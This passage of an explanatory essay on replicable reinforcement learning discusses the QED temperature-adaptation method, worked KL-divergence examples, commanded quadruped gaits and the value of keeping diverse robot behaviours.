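For the cup robot, rounding would also settle the tie between left and right. If both routes' values round to the same number, any fixed rule for breaking ties picks the same side in every run. But the engineer has to save the random numbers used for rounding and reuse them in each run. If a second team uses a different seed, its rounding grids will be in different places, and its robot is not guaranteed to pick the same side.

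Identical policies can still behave differently from one rollout to the next. Eaton and colleagues used a grid world with two goals and several ways to reach them. The agent slips to one side of its intended direction 30% of the time, so copies of the same policy can end up at different goals.

A floor of 100 cells is also far simpler than a robot with continuous joint angles. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the theory beyond tables of states. According to Hussing and colleagues, a method based on this line of theory increased agreement between neural-network policies on a small set of Atari games, but only for discrete actions.

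### Policies that nearly agree

Hussing and colleagues relax the requirement from identical policies to similar ones, which lets them work with neural networks and continuous motor commands. They measure the disagreement between training runs like this:

1. Train several policies with different seeds.
2. Run all of them and pool the states they visit.
3. In each pooled state, calculate the divergence between the action distributions of every pair of policies.
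4. Average over all states and pairs.

The experiments measure divergence as the KL divergence between two policies, averaged over both orders. Disagreements in states that none of the policies visits don't affect the score. Each training method also has its own pool of states, so the scores of two methods are computed on different states.

The approach builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which SAC uses. The policy receives its usual reward plus a bonus for randomness, scaled by the temperature α. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return, including the bonus, after taking action a in state s. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/α). At a low temperature it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and raising the temperature makes it choose more evenly among actions.

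At a low temperature, a small difference between two runs' estimates can make their policies choose different actions. Hussing and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature limits how much the policies differ. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' estimates for any action in a state. If both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ in that state, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

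The proof splits the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an action into two parts. The first is the difference in estimates divided by the temperature, and the second comes from scaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Each part is at most κ.

For the cup robot, suppose run 1 estimates a return of −10.0 for going left and −10.2 for going right, and run 2 estimates the reverse. Δ is then 0.2.

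| Temperature | Run 1 goes left | Run 2 goes left | KL divergence | Bound (2κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 3.86 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 |

At the highest temperature, the two runs agree almost perfectly, but only because both policies choose left or right with nearly equal probability. With left counted as 0 and right as 1, the total variance over both runs is 0.25 in every row. At a temperature of 0.05, 93% of that variance is between the two runs, but at a temperature of 2, more than 99% is within them. Raising the temperature would therefore give the person at the table a robot that changes sides from trip to trip instead of one that changes sides after an update.

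Hussing and colleagues therefore want a high temperature only while the estimates disagree. They prove that, in an idealised version of training where both runs share a temperature, the disagreement shrinks by at least the discount factor each round. The temperature falls with the disagreement to a small minimum, and both runs end up close to the best possible return.

### How QED sets the temperature

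In practice, a training run can't see the estimates of another run. Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), the method that Hussing and colleagues propose, uses a substitute. Many algorithms already train two critics side by side, and QED treats the difference between them as a stand-in for the difference between runs:

1. In a given state, draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. Have both critics estimate the value of each action, and take the eight absolute differences.
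3. Combine them into one number with an expectile, a kind of average that here gives nine times as much weight to differences above the result as to those below it.
4. Divide by k times the number of action dimensions, where the user chooses k. A smaller k gives a higher temperature.
5. Keep the result between a minimum, which SAC's usual method sets, and a maximum of 0.2.

Suppose seven of the differences are 0.1 and one is 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.15 and the expectile is 0.325. For a robot with six motors and k = 0.4, the temperature is 0.325/2.4, or about 0.14. With k = 0.1 it would be 0.54, so the program caps it at 0.2. Whenever the cap applies, the temperature is lower than the formula's value, which weakens the link to the theorem.

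The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions and policies of exactly the form above. The trained robots use continuous commands and bell-shaped action distributions, so for them the theorem serves as motivation and doesn't guarantee a particular level of agreement.

Hussing and colleagues support using disagreement between the two critics as a substitute for disagreement between runs by showing that tasks where the critics disagree early in training are also tasks where separate runs disagree later. The early disagreement accounts for 77% of the variation between tasks in later disagreement. But QED sets a temperature for each state, and a comparison of whole tasks can't show that the critics disagree in the same states as separate runs do. Both critics also learn from the same data, so they may share a mistake that another run wouldn't make.

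High temperatures can also make training fail. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, at −2 and 2, the learner had data only on actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on −2. At 0.15, it tried actions far outside the data, where the critic's estimates were much too high, and drifted away from both good actions. QED therefore needs a base algorithm that can handle such errors. Hussing and colleagues used SAC with layer normalisation, which limits the overestimates, and MAD-SAC, which also trains the critic on data from a learned model of the environment.

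### Two orders of magnitude

For each method, Hussing and colleagues trained ten policies with different seeds on 18 simulated control tasks, and ran each final policy 20 times. QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of roughly 100 with both base algorithms. The return didn't fall when k was well chosen.

At the strongest settings, which gave the lowest divergence, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC lost more than 10%. Part of this loss comes from slower learning, because the policy keeps exploring until its critics give similar value estimates. The variation in return between runs fell by up to half with MAD-SAC but didn't fall with SAC, because some SAC runs became unstable and failed to learn. QED adds little computation to each update.

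A simpler alternative is to fix the temperature at a high value. This also reduced the divergence, but at the lowest level of divergence the average return was about 7% lower than with QED, so adapting the temperature seems worthwhile.

The clearest sign of a change in movement comes from the running cheetah. Three ordinary policies started from the same position, but one began with a small hop, another with a walk, and the third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Three QED policies all started with a wide jump. This comparison covers only the first 25 steps of one task.

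### Do the runs agree because each policy is vaguer?

Broad action distributions overlap more easily than narrow ones. For one motor, if two policies' commands have the same standard deviation σ and their averages are d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). With averages 0.5 apart, the divergence is 50 when σ is 0.05 and 0.5 when σ is 0.5. Increasing σ tenfold would therefore cut the divergence a hundredfold, as much as in the experiments, without bringing the average commands any closer.

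Hussing and colleagues checked for this by running the MAD-SAC policies for 100 steps, 20 times each, and adding up the distances between different policies' actions at every step. QED reduced this distance considerably, and stronger settings reduced it more. The researchers conclude that the average commands did move closer together, and I think the check rules out the simplest version of the objection.

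Part of the drop in action distance could come from smaller commands rather than more similar behaviour. A bonus for randomness can make commands smaller, as He and colleagues found when they measured entropy after fitting commands into their allowed range. If two policies with different gaits both halved all their commands, the distance between their actions would halve too. The returns stayed high, so smaller commands are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Dividing the action distance by the typical size of the commands would settle whether they contributed to the drop.

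KL divergence can also be large when two policies send a motor nearly the same command, so a hundredfold drop doesn't mean that the robots' behaviour became a hundred times more alike. These policies choose an unbounded number and then squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1. If two policies choose 3 and 5 on average, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, their divergence is 8, yet the motor would receive about 0.995 from one and 0.9999 from the other. Some of the large divergences between ordinary policies may therefore have had little effect on how the robot moved.

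Even with QED, the divergence often stayed above 1 on tasks with many motors. Hussing and colleagues regard 1 as an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. Even at a divergence of 1, the average commands for a single motor can differ by 1.4 standard deviations.

These comparisons are all between policies from different runs, so they don't show whether each policy became steadier. If the installed robot samples its actions, a broader distribution makes its rollouts vary more. If it always uses the average command, that source of variation disappears, but the others remain. The missing test is to run each checkpoint many times from the same start, with and without QED, and compare the distances between its own rollouts.

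### Telling the robot which behaviour to use

When several behaviours earn the same return, someone can also tell the robot which one to use. Macé, Boige and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, train a single network that takes a target behaviour descriptor as input. The network learns from recorded trajectories of many policies in an archive and predicts the actions that produce the requested behaviour.

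The design comes from the Decision Transformer, which takes a target return instead of a target descriptor. With a target return of −10, the cup robot could pass the table on either side, whereas a target descriptor of 0 specifies the left. The network receives the same target at every step. Macé and colleagues also tried updating the target during the rollout, but the results were worse.

A network trained to copy an archive can be only as dependable as its examples. If the archive lists a policy as going left because of one lucky rollout, the training data mislabel its behaviour. The same work introduced a search method that replaces a stored policy only if the new one has both a higher return and a smaller spread. Flageat and colleagues found that this strict rule can get stuck, because it rejects any policy with a larger spread, even one that could lead to a better policy later.

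Gait commands are more direct. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained one policy to use 11 different gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground. Each leg has an oscillator, a clock that tracks where the leg is in its stride, and a command links the four clocks. If θ_i is the position of leg i in its stride, then

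rate of change of θ_i = ω_i + Σ_j r_j · w_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i − φ_ij)

Here ω_i is leg i's own speed, r_j is the size of leg j's oscillation, and w_ij is the strength of the link between them. The command sets φ_ij, how far leg j should be ahead of leg i. If leg j gets too far ahead, leg i speeds up until the gap is right. With only two legs, r_j = 1 and the study's value of w_ij = 10, a small timing error shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 0.12 seconds.

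A command also distinguishes a trot from a pace, which the foot-contact descriptor couldn't do. Training can no longer turn one gait into the other, because the policy controls the speed and size of the strides but not which legs move together.

In simulation, the robot's feet were typically on the ground for 95–100% of the time the commanded gait required. The main exceptions were wide gaps, where there was nowhere to put a foot. The policy also ran on two physical robots. These percentages measure how well the robot follows the command, not how closely its rollouts repeat. The policy still sets body height, foot clearance and step frequency itself, any of which could differ between rollouts or training runs.

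Commanding a gait doesn't necessarily make the robot perform worse. Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy without links between the legs, so that any gait could emerge. In most conditions, at least one commanded gait did better than this policy on a given measure, although the free policy usually had the smoothest joint motion. But it is hard to know which gait to command. A trot, for example, used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain.

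They therefore trained a second network to choose the gait. This network sometimes switches rapidly between two gaits that are almost equally good, which brings back some of the variation that the command removed. Near people, an engineer could turn this network off and accept a slightly less efficient gait.

### Why keep more than one behaviour?

If every training run produces the same policy, every robot has the same weaknesses. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of failing on an unfamiliar floor. The chance that ten such policies all fail is about 6 in a million if they fail independently, but 30% if they are identical. Real policies for the same task lie somewhere between these extremes, but making them all alike removes whatever protection their differences provided.

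Damage is the best-documented case. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues could recover from losing a leg because it had thousands of other gaits to try. A single gait, however repeatable, would have been useless if it depended on the missing leg. Terrain can also make a range of gaits useful. Each of Bellegarda and Ijspeert's 11 gaits was the best, or tied for best, in at least one combination of terrain, speed and measure. This includes the pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

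Hussing and colleagues leave open when it is better to preserve differences between runs than to remove them. A robot that works near people can avoid much of this conflict by storing many behaviours and using the same one every day. ARIA is designed to produce this kind of archive, which can contain thousands of behaviours that differ from one another but each repeat closely. Repeatability also matters for a damaged robot, because a gait listed as keeping weight off the front left leg is no help if it does so in only half of its rollouts.

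The person at the table then has to learn a new behaviour only when the robot has a reason to change, such as when one of its legs breaks or its route is blocked. The robot can signal that change before it moves, which is impossible for a policy whose route changes with a centimetre of placement error.
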